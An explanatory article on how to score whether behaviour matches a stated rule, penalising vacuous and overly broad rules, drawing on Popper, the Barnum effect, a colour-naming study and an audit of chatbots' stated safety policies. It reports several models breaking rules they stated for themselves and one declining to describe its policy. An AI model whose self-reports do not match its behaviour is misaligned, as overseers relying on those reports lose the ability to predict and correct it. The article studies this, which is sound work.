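# Penalizing vacuous and overly general rules when scoring whether behaviour matches a stated rule

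## How is behaviour scored against a stated rule?

Both people and large language models can describe how they make a decision, but the description may not match what they go on to do. This matters because some plans for supervising AI systems rely on what a model says about its own reasoning. One way to test the match is to ask for a rule and then watch the behaviour it should govern. In such an experiment, a *stated rule* is whatever a person or model says governs its own responses in a task, such as choosing a colour name for an object or deciding which requests to refuse.

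Researchers first elicit the rule, usually with a question on a form or in a prompt. For each case in the task, they then work out which responses the rule allows, called the rule's *permitted set* for that case. They count any actual response outside that set as a *violation*. The *consistency score* is the share of responses that are not violations.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model did nothing, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. That rule requires doing nothing in every dilemma with equal numbers. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, however, GPT-5.2 swerved. One of its two responses violated the rule, so its consistency score was 50%.

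### From a sentence to a permitted set

For a task with N cases, write P(x) for the permitted set in case x. Then:

consistency score = (number of cases in which the response belongs to P(x)) ÷ N

The count is mechanical once P(x) exists, but translating an English sentence into P(x) is harder. Suppose an experimenter shows outline drawings of an apple, each partly red and otherwise white, and accepts only the responses "red" and "white". Three sentences a participant might offer translate as follows.

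| Stated rule | Permitted when the apple is 30% red | Permitted when the apple is 70% red |
|---|---|---|
| "I call it red if at least 60% of it is red, and otherwise white." | white | red |
| "If at least 60% of it is red, I call it red." | red, white | red |
| "It depends on the apple." | red, white | red, white |

Many speakers who left off "and otherwise white" would still mean it. Taken literally, though, their sentence doesn't cover the apple that is 30% red, so both responses go into the permitted set. A scorer who adds the missing half gets a stricter rule, which may give the same behaviour a lower score. "It depends on the apple" is a *vacuous rule*, meaning that its permitted set contains every possible response in every case, so no behaviour can violate it. Vague rules inflate the score because the formula doesn't adjust for how many responses P(x) contains.

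Published work often reports the consistency score as *faithfulness*. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide enough range of new examples, including unfamiliar kinds. Mayne and colleagues say a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. A count of violations captures only part of either idea, because a rule such as "it depends" can never be violated but doesn't help anyone predict the model's behaviour.

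Faithfulness in this behavioural sense is a match between words and responses. An account of internal causes would have to identify what inside the model or the person produced the response, and quite different mechanisms can produce the same one. On these grounds, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that the usual tests measure only the self-consistency of a model's outputs, which is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. Some researchers still use the word "faithfulness" for what these tests measure. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) argues that when a change to an input changes the output, the tester learns something true about what the model's reasoning depends on, and can check whether the explanation reflects it.

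### A rule in the form of a number

The Graded Color Attribution study, from April 2026, is one of the clearest examples of the three steps. It tested 173 people and five vision-language models (language models that also take images as input): GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and the smaller Qwen 3.5-9B.

The researchers took black-and-white outline drawings and coloured in a chosen share of each object's pixels, at 13 levels from 0% to 100%. Some objects got their usual colour, such as red for an apple, and others got an unlikely one, such as blue for a strawberry. A third set consisted of plain shapes, such as circles and triangles, which have no expected colour. Each level kept the coloured patches from the level below and added more, so the evidence for the colour name increased from one level to the next.

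To elicit the rule, the researchers asked what percentage of an object's pixels must be a colour for the object to count as that colour. People answered with a slider, one group before naming any colours and another afterwards. The researchers asked models the question in four ways: in the same turn as the colour question, before it with the image shown, before it without the image, or after it.

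Let θ be the stated threshold and τ the share of the object that has the colour. If τ is at least θ, the permitted set contains only the colour name; if τ is below θ, it contains every answer except the colour name. A person with a threshold of 60% who calls an apple red at 40% coverage has violated the rule, and one who calls it white has not. Each participant is scored only against their own threshold, so nobody can be wrong about the colour in the ordinary sense. People who had worked through the same set of drawings barely agreed on where the threshold should be (the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of agreement between raters, was close to zero).

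Participants' stated thresholds averaged about 60% coverage when the question came first and 52% when it came last, but they began to use the colour name at far lower coverage, about 33% and 26%. Between those values, they used the name where their own rule said it didn't apply. Agreement with the stated thresholds fell to about 30% at the hardest levels, near half coverage, where participants also reported the least confidence. When the researchers replaced each stated threshold with one derived from the participant's own colour choices, agreement stayed above 80% throughout. Because those thresholds were fitted to the same responses they were scored on, this result is closer to a ceiling for rules of this type than to a test of what participants knew.

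People often broke their rules according to the score as defined, but the researchers conclude that they largely follow their rules and misjudge coverage. In earlier experiments, viewers overestimated proportions by 10% to 20% even in simple displays, and in this study stated and actual thresholds fell together when the question came last. The explanation is plausible but not established. When the rule came first, the gap was about 27 percentage points, which is more than the earlier experiments would explain. Participants also gave only a colour and a confidence rating for each drawing, not an estimate of its coverage.

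The researchers did ask the models to estimate what percentage of the pixels had the colour. GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 both gave figures close to the truth. GPT-5 mini still broke its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with strong colour associations, and errors in estimation cannot account for those violations. Such errors may account for some of the violations by GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5-9B, which all tended to overestimate.

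The models were less consistent on drawings of objects in their usual colours than on plain shapes with a similar density of colour. The gap ranged from 5 percentage points (Claude Opus 4.6) to 32 (Qwen 3.5-9B). For people it was 2 points and could have been chance. A model that recognises an apple seems to lean towards answering "red", whatever threshold it has just given.

Consistency was near 100% for every model at 0% and 100% coverage and lowest between about 20% and 50%. Any threshold above zero gives a wholly white apple the same permitted set, so the end points raise the average while hardly testing the rule. An experimenter who added more end-point cases would report a higher score for the same model.

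The models' stated rules also varied with how they were asked and what they were shown. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw an apple that was 10% red and answered in a single reply, it gave a threshold of 30% but called the apple red, violating its own rule. When it had to give a threshold before seeing any image, it chose 65% and then called the apple white. When it named the colour first, it answered white and then gave a threshold of 75%. Across all five models, the stated threshold rose gradually with the amount of colour in the picture, except when the model stated the rule before seeing the picture. A model's consistency score therefore depends on how the question is asked as much as on the model.

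None of these rules was vacuous, because participants stated them with a slider. Each slider position is a number that divides the 13 levels into those at which the colour name is permitted and those at which it is not. No position permits both "red" and "not red" for the same drawing, so even a participant who thinks "it depends" has to state a rule that behaviour can contradict. The drawback is that participants who judge apples and triangles differently have no way to say so.

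Other numeric formats leave equally little room for a vague answer. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to give particular weights to the attributes of the options in a choice. It then asked the models to report those weights as numbers and compared the reports with the weights that a regression estimated from their actual choices. It scored the match by correlation instead of by counting violations, and the correlations were 0.54 and 0.50.

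### A rule in free text

If participants answer in their own words, they can say "it depends on the object", and the scorer has to interpret the answer instead of calculating a score from a slider. In a 2016 experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues, participants learned to pick out objects by a hidden rule about size, colour and shape, and described the rule they were using. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, report that these descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying, and that the earlier team left them out of its analysis.

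ArticulateRules, a dataset that Sherburn and colleagues built mostly in 2023 for models now several generations old, was an early attempt to judge free-text rules from language models. A simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", determines whether short strings of words are labelled true or false. The model is given a few dozen labelled strings and has to label a new one. Some of the new strings are adversarial: they misspell, translate or change the case of the key word to distinguish the intended rule from similar ones. The researchers then ask the model to state the rule in a sentence. This explanation carries much weight only if the model labels both ordinary and adversarial strings well, because only then do the researchers know a rule that closely predicts its behaviour.

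Another language model, GPT-4, judges whether the stated rule is equivalent to the expected one, with some worked examples to guide it. It was right on about 95% of 78 pairs that people had already labelled. The researchers also read 200 of the 480 answers from the main comparison, partly to look for unexpected rules that still fitted the model's behaviour. They would have counted such answers as correct, but found none.

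GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three rules it classified best, while GPT-3 did so 7% of the time on its own best three. Yet the two models were about equally good at following the rules, labelling the adversarial strings with 93% and 90% accuracy. Sherburn and colleagues add that a high score would be necessary but not sufficient evidence of self-explanation, since a model could infer the rule from the examples it was given without using any information about its own processing.

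ArticulateRules does not count violations. It uses permitted sets only implicitly, by treating two rules as equivalent when they permit the same label for every string. This protects well against vagueness, since "it depends on the words" is not equivalent to "contains the word 'lizard'" and earns nothing. But the protection depends on an answer key, which the researchers have only because they chose the rule. No such key exists for colour names or for a chatbot's policy on refusing requests.

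Loo and colleagues came closer to the three-step design. They gave GPT-4 a text version of the 2016 task and had it state a rule before labelling each new set of objects. GPT-3.5 translated each rule into Python, and the researchers corrected the translations by hand for all the simpler rules and a sample of the harder ones. The code gives the one label that the rule permits for each object, which can then be compared automatically with GPT-4's own label. For the simpler rules, 96.3% of labels agreed. By the end of the task, GPT-4 had found a rule equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of those cases, so a model can follow its own rule closely even when that rule is wrong.

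Code that must return true or false forces a definite answer, much as a slider does. If a rule is too vague to determine a label, whoever translates it into Python has to supply the missing detail. The alternative is to set such rules aside. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) does this for chatbots' safety policies, giving any policy too vague to test a separate label, "Opaque".

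## Why are vague and broad rules almost never violated?

A scorer that neither requires a definite answer nor sets vague rules aside applies the same formula to "it depends" as to a precise threshold, and "it depends" scores higher. The reason is clearest with a respondent who pays no attention to the task.

### What random answers score

Suppose each case has K possible responses and someone picks among them with a fair K-sided die. The response in case x falls inside the permitted set with probability |P(x)| ÷ K, where |P(x)| is the number of responses in P(x). Averaging over all N cases gives:

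expected consistency score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (|P(x)| ÷ K)

The right-hand side is also the definition of a rule's *area*, the share of possible responses it permits, averaged over cases. So a random answerer's expected score equals the area of the rule they stated. A threshold rule that permits one of two answers each time has an area of 0.5, so someone answering by die roll scores about 50%. If the rule permits three of four answers, they score about 75%. A vacuous rule has an area of 1, so the respondent scores 100% whatever they answer.

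The same score can therefore mean different things depending on the rule. Over 100 trials with two possible answers, random answers match a fully definite rule 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so they would almost never score 80%. If the rule's area is 0.8, random answers score 80% on average.

Adding a response to the set a rule permits can turn a violation into a non-violation, but never the reverse. Anyone whose rule is imperfect can therefore only gain by loosening it, whether they do so out of caution or to get a high score.

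A fair die picks each answer equally often, but real respondents have favourite answers. Someone who says "red" 70% of the time without looking at the pictures will match the rule "I always say red" 70% of the time, although the area of that rule is only 0.5. Area measures how much a rule permits, and this can differ from how easily a particular respondent can satisfy it.

### Five routes to an undeserved score

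The simplest way for a rule to avoid being violated is to permit every behaviour, as "it depends" does. A correction that subtracts the rule's area, meaning the share of possible behaviours it permits, reduces such a rule's score to zero.

A rule that lists many allowed answers can sound specific but be almost as hard to break as one that allows any answer. Suppose participants choose from ten colour names to describe a red and white apple, and one promises to answer red, white, pink, orange, brown, yellow, grey, black or blue, depending on the shade. Only green is missing, so random answers would score 90%. Subtracting the area, which is the share of possible answers the rule allows, removes most of the credit. The participant still gets some credit for avoiding green, which hardly anyone would call the apple anyway. The scorer should therefore also check whether a trivial rule does just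 as well.

Escape clauses are harder to deal with because they leave the main rule looking precise. For example, a respondent might say, "I call it red if at least 60% of it is red, unless that feels wrong." With no record of what felt wrong, the respondent can attribute every apparent violation to the clause. If the scorer accepts this, a rule with 20 violations in 100 trials goes from 80% to 100% with no change in behaviour. Subtracting the area helps only if the scorer includes the clause when working out the permitted sets. A scorer who calculates the area from the 60% threshold, then uses the clause to excuse violations, will report a precise rule with no violations. The experimenter has to prevent this before scoring, either by asking before each answer whether the clause applies or by deciding to score the rule without it.

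Conditions that an experimenter can't check cause a milder form of this problem. In the audit of chatbots' safety policies, Mittal leaves some harmless requests out of the score when nothing in them clearly matches the condition under which the model said it would comply. This avoids giving unearned credit but tests the policy on fewer cases.

The fourth way a rule can avoid being violated is by leaving most cases undecided. Taken literally, "If at least 90% of it is red, I call it red" decides only a few drawings. A rule's *coverage* is the share of cases in which it excludes at least one response. A score for a rule like this should be reported with its coverage, or with a separate score for the cases the rule decides.

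Finally, a rule that is easy to break in principle may rarely be broken because the respondent would usually behave that way anyway. "I always say red" excludes an answer in every case, so it has full coverage and, with two possible answers, the same area as a careful threshold rule. It still scores well if the respondent says "red" most of the time. *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026), the report of the Graded Color Attribution study, found that people and models used the colour name nearly 100% of the time once the colour filled more than 55% of the object. "I always use the colour name" would almost never fail on those drawings. At 20%, about 70% of people's answers for familiar objects were "white", so the same rule would usually fail. Its score depends on which drawings the experimenter includes, and neither area nor coverage reflects this. The correction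 is to compare the stated rule with a *baseline rule*, a trivial rule such as "always give the most common answer", and to give credit only for doing better.

### Four rules for the same 100 answers

An invented example compares these effects. One respondent names the colour of 100 partly coloured drawings, answering "red" on 70 and "white" on 30. (Participants in the real study also had a third button for a colour that wasn't in the picture, as an attention check.) The answers stay fixed, and only the respondent's stated rule varies.

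Rule A is "it depends". Rule B, like a threshold, permits exactly one answer on each trial, and that answer matches the respondent's on 80 trials. Rule C permits exactly one answer on 50 trials, matches the respondent's answer on 40 of them, and permits both answers on the rest. Rule D is "always red".

| Stated rule | Trials decided | Violations | Consistency score | Expected score of random answers |
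|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "it depends" | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| C: decides half the trials | 50 | 10 | 90% | 75% |
| B: decides every trial | 100 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| D: "always red" | 100 | 30 | 70% | 50% |

The raw scores rank the rules A, C, B, D, so the emptiest rule comes first. B and C are equally accurate where they commit to an answer: 80 out of 100 and 40 out of 50 are both 80%. All of C's ten-point lead comes from the trials on which it excludes nothing. With two possible answers, the general relation is:

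consistency score = 1 − c × (1 − h)

Here c is the coverage and h is the share of decided trials on which the rule matches the answer. As long as h is below 1, lowering c raises the score. If a respondent started with Rule B and withdrew its verdict on 50 randomly chosen trials, the expected score would rise from 80% to 90%. Withdrawing all of the verdicts would raise it to 100%.

Rule D scores lowest here only because the respondent's answers are not very lopsided. If the respondent had said "red" on 95 trials, D would have scored 95%, above B's 80% and C's 90% in the table. D helps an observer who doesn't know which answer is more common. But an observer who already knows the 70/30 split can predict 70 answers correctly by always guessing "red". Rules A and D don't improve on that, while B raises the number to 80.

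### Popper on what a theory forbids

The idea that a claim's content lies in what it excludes is best known from the philosophy of science. In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudoscience, Popper (1957) describes developing it in Vienna in 1919, when his friends admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler and saw confirmations of these thinkers' theories everywhere. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case immediately, though he had never seen the child, and said he was confident because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would now presumably count this case as part of that experience too.

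Popper gives the example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. A follower of Freud could attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation. A follower of Adler could attribute both to feelings of inferiority, since one man needed to prove that he dared to commit the crime and the other that he dared to attempt the rescue. If either theory were scored as a stated rule, it would get 100% because it permits both acts.

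Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend. If photographs of the 1919 eclipse had shown no shift in the stars' positions, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that "Every 'good' scientific theory is a prohibition", and that a theory is better the more it forbids.

By that standard, Rule B is better than Rule A, but so is Rule D, which forbids "white" on all 100 trials. Popper also held that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something incompatible with it. Anyone who knows the 70/30 split already expects "red", so D's correct predictions of "red" are not risky and should not count as confirmations.

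Escape clauses resemble what Popper called a conventionalist stratagem, in which a theory's admirers reinterpret it after a failure so that the failure no longer counts. Popper's safeguard was to lay down the criteria of refutation beforehand, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. For a stated rule, that means fixing the permitted sets before anyone looks at the responses.

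Popper's logic can supply only part of the correction, because it treats one genuine counterexample as enough to refute a universal claim. Taken strictly, it would refute rules B, C and D and leave only "it depends". Popper did accept that in practice a single conflicting observation is not enough, since the observation may be mistaken. A consistency score instead tolerates violations because a rule with some exceptions can still be a useful guide to behaviour. Popper gives a reason to consider how much a rule forbids, but not a way to weigh that against how often the rule fails.

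### Descriptions that fit everyone

The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl used Popper's ideas to criticize psychology. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) complained that theories in its "soft" areas are seldom refuted or corroborated, and fade away as people lose interest. Long before that, psychologists had shown in a classroom demonstration how strongly people can agree with an empty description.

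A nightclub graphologist told the psychologist Bertram Forer that reading character from handwriting must be scientific because clients agreed with the readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes the test that followed. Thirty-nine students in an introductory psychology class filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their own name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book sold at newsstands. Forer used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart so that they couldn't compare sketches.

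The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5, and marked each statement true, false or uncertain. The average rating was about 4.3, and 34 of the 39 students gave a 4 or a 5. On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements, which would be a consistency score of 78%, even though Forer prepared the sketch without using any student's answers.

Some of the statements were hard to contradict for the reasons described above. One told students that they were sociable at some times and reserved at others, which fits almost any behaviour, and 34 accepted it. Another told them that they tended to be critical of themselves, which is more definite but true of most people, and 38 accepted it. Only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, and 18 that their sexual adjustment had presented problems. These two statements were more likely to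 be wrong, but they were also less flattering, and we can't tell from Forer's figures which difference explains the lower acceptance.

The students' approval of the sketch also extended to the questionnaire. All but one rated the questionnaire 4 or 5 as a way of revealing personality, and these ratings had no significant relation to how many statements a student had accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4. An evaluator who takes a high consistency score as proof that a model understands itself makes much the same unsupported inference.

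Forer gave nobody a genuine description, so the class had nothing to compare the sketch with. Later studies included genuine descriptions for comparison. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in their review *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, found repeated evidence that people rate generic sketches as good or excellent descriptions of themselves. They object to calling this gullibility, because many of the statements people accept do fit them. In one experiment they review (Harris and Greene, 1984), participants rated generic sketches as more accurate than genuine results from a personality inventory, but also as less individual. They could tell that a sketch was generic when asked about that separately. The evidence is mixed, since participants in several other studies thought the generic sketch was truer of themselves than of people in general. Still, it suggests that accuracy and individuality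 need to be measured separately, and a count of violations measures only accuracy.

The review also quotes Norman Sundberg's 1955 classification of such statements as vague, double-headed ("cheerful but sometimes depressed"), typical of the reader's group, or favourable. The first three kinds correspond closely to rules that permit everything, rules that allow any of several broad alternatives, and rules that describe behaviour that is common anyway. Favourable statements have no counterpart when the scorer only counts violations.

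The effect has lasted. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), Gonthier and Thomassin gave a brief fake personality test online to 2,269 psychology students in five successive cohorts. 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% said they would be willing to use it as psychologists. People can show similar trust in a supposed computer program. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (2021), participants who all received the same vague report rated the algorithm's accuracy at an average of 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9.

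The name "Barnum effect" comes from *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (Meehl, 1956). Meehl borrowed it from a colleague's joke about describing personality in the style of the showman P. T. Barnum, and applied it to clinical reports that fit a patient "largely or wholly by virtue of their triviality". For example, a psychologist can safely say that a psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others, because this is true of most psychiatric patients. Meehl wanted psychologists to judge such statements against the *base rate*, the frequency of the trait among the patients they see.

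One of Meehl's examples shows how demanding that can be. In a clinic where 10% of patients are psychotic, a test correctly identifies 85% of the psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, it misses 15 of the 100 who are psychotic and wrongly flags 135 of the other 900, making 150 errors. A clinician who followed the rule "never psychotic", the clinical equivalent of "always red", would make only 100, even though the test carries information about who is psychotic. Meehl's calculation treats both kinds of error as equally serious. If missing a psychotic patient is much worse than a false alarm, the test may still be worth using.

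Meehl also reported a study that made this kind of comparison with whole descriptions. Charles Halbower, a doctoral student at Minnesota, chose four profiles on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Clinicians described patients with each profile by sorting 154 statements according to how well they applied, and Halbower averaged the results for five typical patients per profile. He then used each average as the description of any new patient with that profile. For four new outpatients, one per profile, these descriptions correlated with those given by the patients' therapists at 0.88, 0.84, 0.69 and 0.68.

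Those figures would be less impressive if psychiatric patients were all much alike, so Halbower also had four clinicians describe the "average patient" and pooled their answers. For the patient with the 0.88 result, this stereotype had a correlation of 0.74, higher than that of any clinician who had read the patient's questionnaire. For the other three patients, its correlation was between 0.09 and 0.32. The 0.88 was therefore a modest gain over the stereotype, while the 0.69 was a large one, because the stereotype's correlation for that patient was only 0.09. The individual figures are uncertain because there was only one outpatient per profile. The stereotype also came from clinicians' impressions, and an average calculated from the clinic's actual patients might have been harder to beat.

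## How much have vague rules changed published scores?

Few studies of stated rules report scores both with and without the vague ones. Mittal's April 2026 audit of chatbots' safety policies seems to be the only one that does so for rules in free text. Its highest score drops from 0.800 to 0.568 when rules too vague to test count against the model. When *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let models answer "it depends" to questions about which of two values matters more, the correlation between one model's stated and actual priorities rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Both effects are large, but they are harder to interpret because each study's treatment of vague answers also changed which cases counted.

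### Opaque rules in an audit of safety policies

Mittal named the method the Symbolic-Neural Consistency Audit and applied it to four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each model described its policy on 45 categories of request, such as copyright infringement and hate speech, by answering five questions: how it responds by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the framing of a request matters, and how it would summarize the whole policy in one sentence.

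DeepSeek-V3.1, acting as judge, then sorted the policies into four types. Under an Absolute policy, the model refuses every request in the category. Under a Conditional policy, it refuses unless some condition holds, such as an educational purpose. Under an Adaptive policy, its answer may also depend on framing, such as whether the request is presented as fiction. An Opaque policy is too vague to test.

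To see what the models actually did, Mittal gave each one 11,874 prompts from three public benchmarks, for a total of 47,496 observations. Most of the prompts came from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a collection of unsafe requests that tests whether models refuse. The audit used ten original prompts per category and 20 rewordings of each, for example in slang, dialect or Chinese.

Each model's overall score is the average of its consistency scores across categories. Opaque categories get no score and don't count toward the average. Individual prompts are also excluded when a policy has no clear implication for them. The table gives the scores, with the number of categories of each type in brackets.

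| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.777 (20) | 0.784 (9) | 1.000 (3) | no score (13) | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.324 (9) | 0.317 (4) | 0.636 (32) | none | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.264 (34) | 0.119 (4) | 0.543 (7) | none | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.214 (36) | 0.180 (5) | 0.611 (4) | none | 0.245 |

o4-mini, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), comes out well ahead, but its average covers only 32 categories. In the other 13 it refused to describe its policy at all. Asked about hate speech, it replied only that it couldn't share that. In practice, then, the Opaque label marks missing policies, not vague ones. No model earned it by answering "it depends", perhaps because the prompt told them to avoid vague principles.

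Mittal's correction multiplies a model's score by one minus its share of Opaque categories. For o4-mini that gives 0.800 × (1 − 0.29) = 0.568, almost level with GPT-4.1, which had no Opaque policies and stays at 0.545. The multiplication has the same effect as putting the 13 categories back into the average with a score of zero, as if o4-mini had broken its policy on every prompt. A scorer could also have put them back with some other value:

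| Treatment of o4-mini's 13 Opaque categories | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Count them as never violated | 0.858 |
| Leave them out | 0.800 |
| Score them like coin flips (0.5) | 0.713 |
| Count them as always violated | 0.568 |

Mittal reports 0.800 and 0.568, and the other two figures are calculated from the same averages. A plain count of violations would have given 0.858, which is 0.29 higher than the penalised score of 0.568. That difference is larger than the original gap between o4-mini and GPT-4.1.

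Scoring a missing policy as zero is harsh, though, because it ranks stating no policy below guessing, and random answers would match a definite policy about half the time. o4-mini also doesn't seem to have behaved badly in the categories where its policies were missing. Its refusal rates over the whole benchmark imply that it refused around 70% of the prompts in those categories, not far below its rate elsewhere. It also gained little by skipping difficult categories. When Mittal restricted all four models to the 32 categories in which every policy had a type, the other three models' scores rose by at most about 0.02.

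How much the penalty lowers scores depends on which model classifies the policies as Opaque. Mittal had GPT-4o classify all 180 policies again, and it agreed with DeepSeek-V3.1 on 156 of them, or 86.7%. Of the 24 disagreements, 18 concerned o4-mini's policies, on which the two judges agreed only 60% of the time. In 13 of those 18, GPT-4o chose Opaque where DeepSeek-V3.1 had chosen Absolute.

Mittal concludes that the 29% opacity rate is conservative. But the disagreement also affects the ranking. Suppose o4-mini had 26 Opaque policies instead of 13, and the relabelled categories scored about as well as its other Absolute ones. Its unpenalised score would hardly change, but its penalised score would fall to about 0.34, well below GPT-4.1's and not far above DeepSeek-V3.1's.

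Mittal describes DeepSeek-V3.1 as external to the four models under test, although it is one of them. There is no sign that DeepSeek-V3.1 benefited from labelling its own policies, since GPT-4o agreed with 43 of the 45 labels it gave them.

### Did looser policies score higher?

All four models scored highest on their Adaptive policies. The difference was large for GPT-4.1, which scored 0.636 on Adaptive policies and 0.324 on Absolute ones. This may be because the scoring rewards looseness. Models that claimed more Absolute policies also tended to score lower overall, but with only four models, the correlation of −0.71 could easily be chance (p = 0.29).

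Mittal assumes that the prompts from *SORRY-Bench* meet none of the conditions a model might name, so Absolute, Conditional and Adaptive policies all imply refusal. For all three, the score is the share of scored prompts that the model refused. A model that refused everything would score 1.000 whichever of these policies it had stated.

Differences between harm categories may account for part of the gap, because each model in effect chose which type of policy each category got. Scores vary widely between categories even within a type. GPT-4.1 gave Adaptive policies for both copyright infringement and religious proselytizing. It refused all ten scored prompts about copyright, for a score of 1.00, and complied with all ten about religion, for a score of 0.00. The religion prompts included a request for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, which few people would call harmful.

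The bigger cause seems to be that GPT-4.1's Adaptive policies were tested on fewer and easier prompts. In Mittal's example of an Absolute policy, on threats and intimidation, the score is based on 207 prompts, nearly all of them rewordings of original prompts. In the examples of Adaptive policies, it is based on ten, which is the number of original prompts in a category.

The totals fit this explanation. If each of GPT-4.1's 32 Adaptive categories had 207 prompts, the model would have broken those policies about 2,400 times, but it had only 1,879 violations of all types combined. With ten prompts in each, it would have broken them about 116 times, which is 6% of 1,879, the share Mittal reports for violations of this type.

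GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original prompts but 23% of the rewordings, so the test of its Absolute policies was much harder. On the original prompts alone, its refusal rate works out at about 75% in the 13 categories with Absolute or Conditional policies and 64% in the Adaptive ones, which reverses the advantage of looser policies. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.1 gives 68% for the stricter policies and 54% for the Adaptive ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, the difference is small and in the other direction, at 56% and 61%.

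The most likely reason for the missing prompts is that the model's stated rules are loose. If a model has said that framing can change its answer, a scorer can't be sure what its policy implies for the same request in slang, and the audit leaves out prompts with no clear prediction. So loose rules probably helped GPT-4.1's score by removing the prompts on which it would have done worst.

About two-thirds of the benchmark drops out for GPT-4.1 in this way. If a scorer had expected refusal on those prompts as well, GPT-4.1's overall score would have been about 0.25 instead of 0.545. Expecting refusal would be unfair to a model that had said framing matters, but the difference is larger than the opacity penalty's effect on o4-mini's score. The penalty captures none of this difference because it applies only to whole categories without a testable policy.

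The copyright comparison shows how misleading this can be. GPT-4.1's Adaptive policy scored 1.00 and o4-mini's Absolute policy scored 0.59, and Mittal credits GPT-4.1 with describing itself accurately and with nuance. But GPT-4.1's score is based on ten original prompts, while o4-mini's includes the rewordings. Mittal notes that o4-mini's shortfall appears only when the rewordings are included, so the two models probably did equally well on the original prompts.

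The audit's results on the other two benchmarks also seem wrong. XSTest mixes safe and unsafe prompts to test whether models refuse too much, and OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look toxic. Under the audit's method, a model with an Absolute policy violates it by answering a safe XSTest prompt. The models refused only 36% to 76% of XSTest prompts, and Llama-3.3-70B, which refused the fewest, claimed Absolute policies in 36 of the 45 categories. There should therefore be many violations, but Mittal reports none and takes this as evidence that the inconsistencies on harmful prompts are genuine.

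More likely, neither XSTest nor OR-Bench entered the scores. The worked example with 207 prompts lists XSTest among its sources, but *SORRY-Bench* alone supplies 210 prompts per category. The method doesn't specify any predictions for OR-Bench. If neither benchmark was scored, about a fifth of the 47,496 observations did not affect the result, and the audit tested policies only where they imply refusal. It could not then have caught a model whose stated policy was to answer some harmless kind of request but which refused in practice.

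### Letting models answer "it depends"

Many researchers who compare models' stated values with their choices rule out vague answers from the start. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and told them to answer yes or no. They then described a self-driving car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one other person, or two in a variant. A model whose real view depends on the numbers must still give a yes or no answer to the general question, so it may seem to contradict itself when the numbers change. Across all their questions, the probability that GPT-4.1 favoured a given principle shifted by an average of 0.37 between the general question and the specific cases. Some of that shift may come from requiring a yes or no answer.

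Mahajan and colleagues used 24 models to test what happens without the restriction. They took 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), which drew on theories of human values and on Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidelines for their models. To get a *stated ranking*, they asked each model 1,200 questions about which of two values should take priority, covering every pair in both orders and five wordings. They then ranked the values by how often the model chose each one.

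The *revealed ranking* comes from 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system chooses between two actions, each supported by some of the 16 values. Each choice counts as a win for the values supporting the chosen action and a loss for those supporting the other. The researchers turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and ranked the values by rating. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if one ranking reverses the other.

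A stated ranking is a kind of stated rule, since a model that ranks privacy above creativity implies what it will do when only those two conflict. If it answers "Depends" or "Equal Preference", it gives no rule for that pair. The researchers dropped these neutral answers because they can't contribute to a strict ranking and would create many ties. Their three conditions differ only in where models could give neutral answers.

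| Neutral answers to questions about values | Neutral answers to dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
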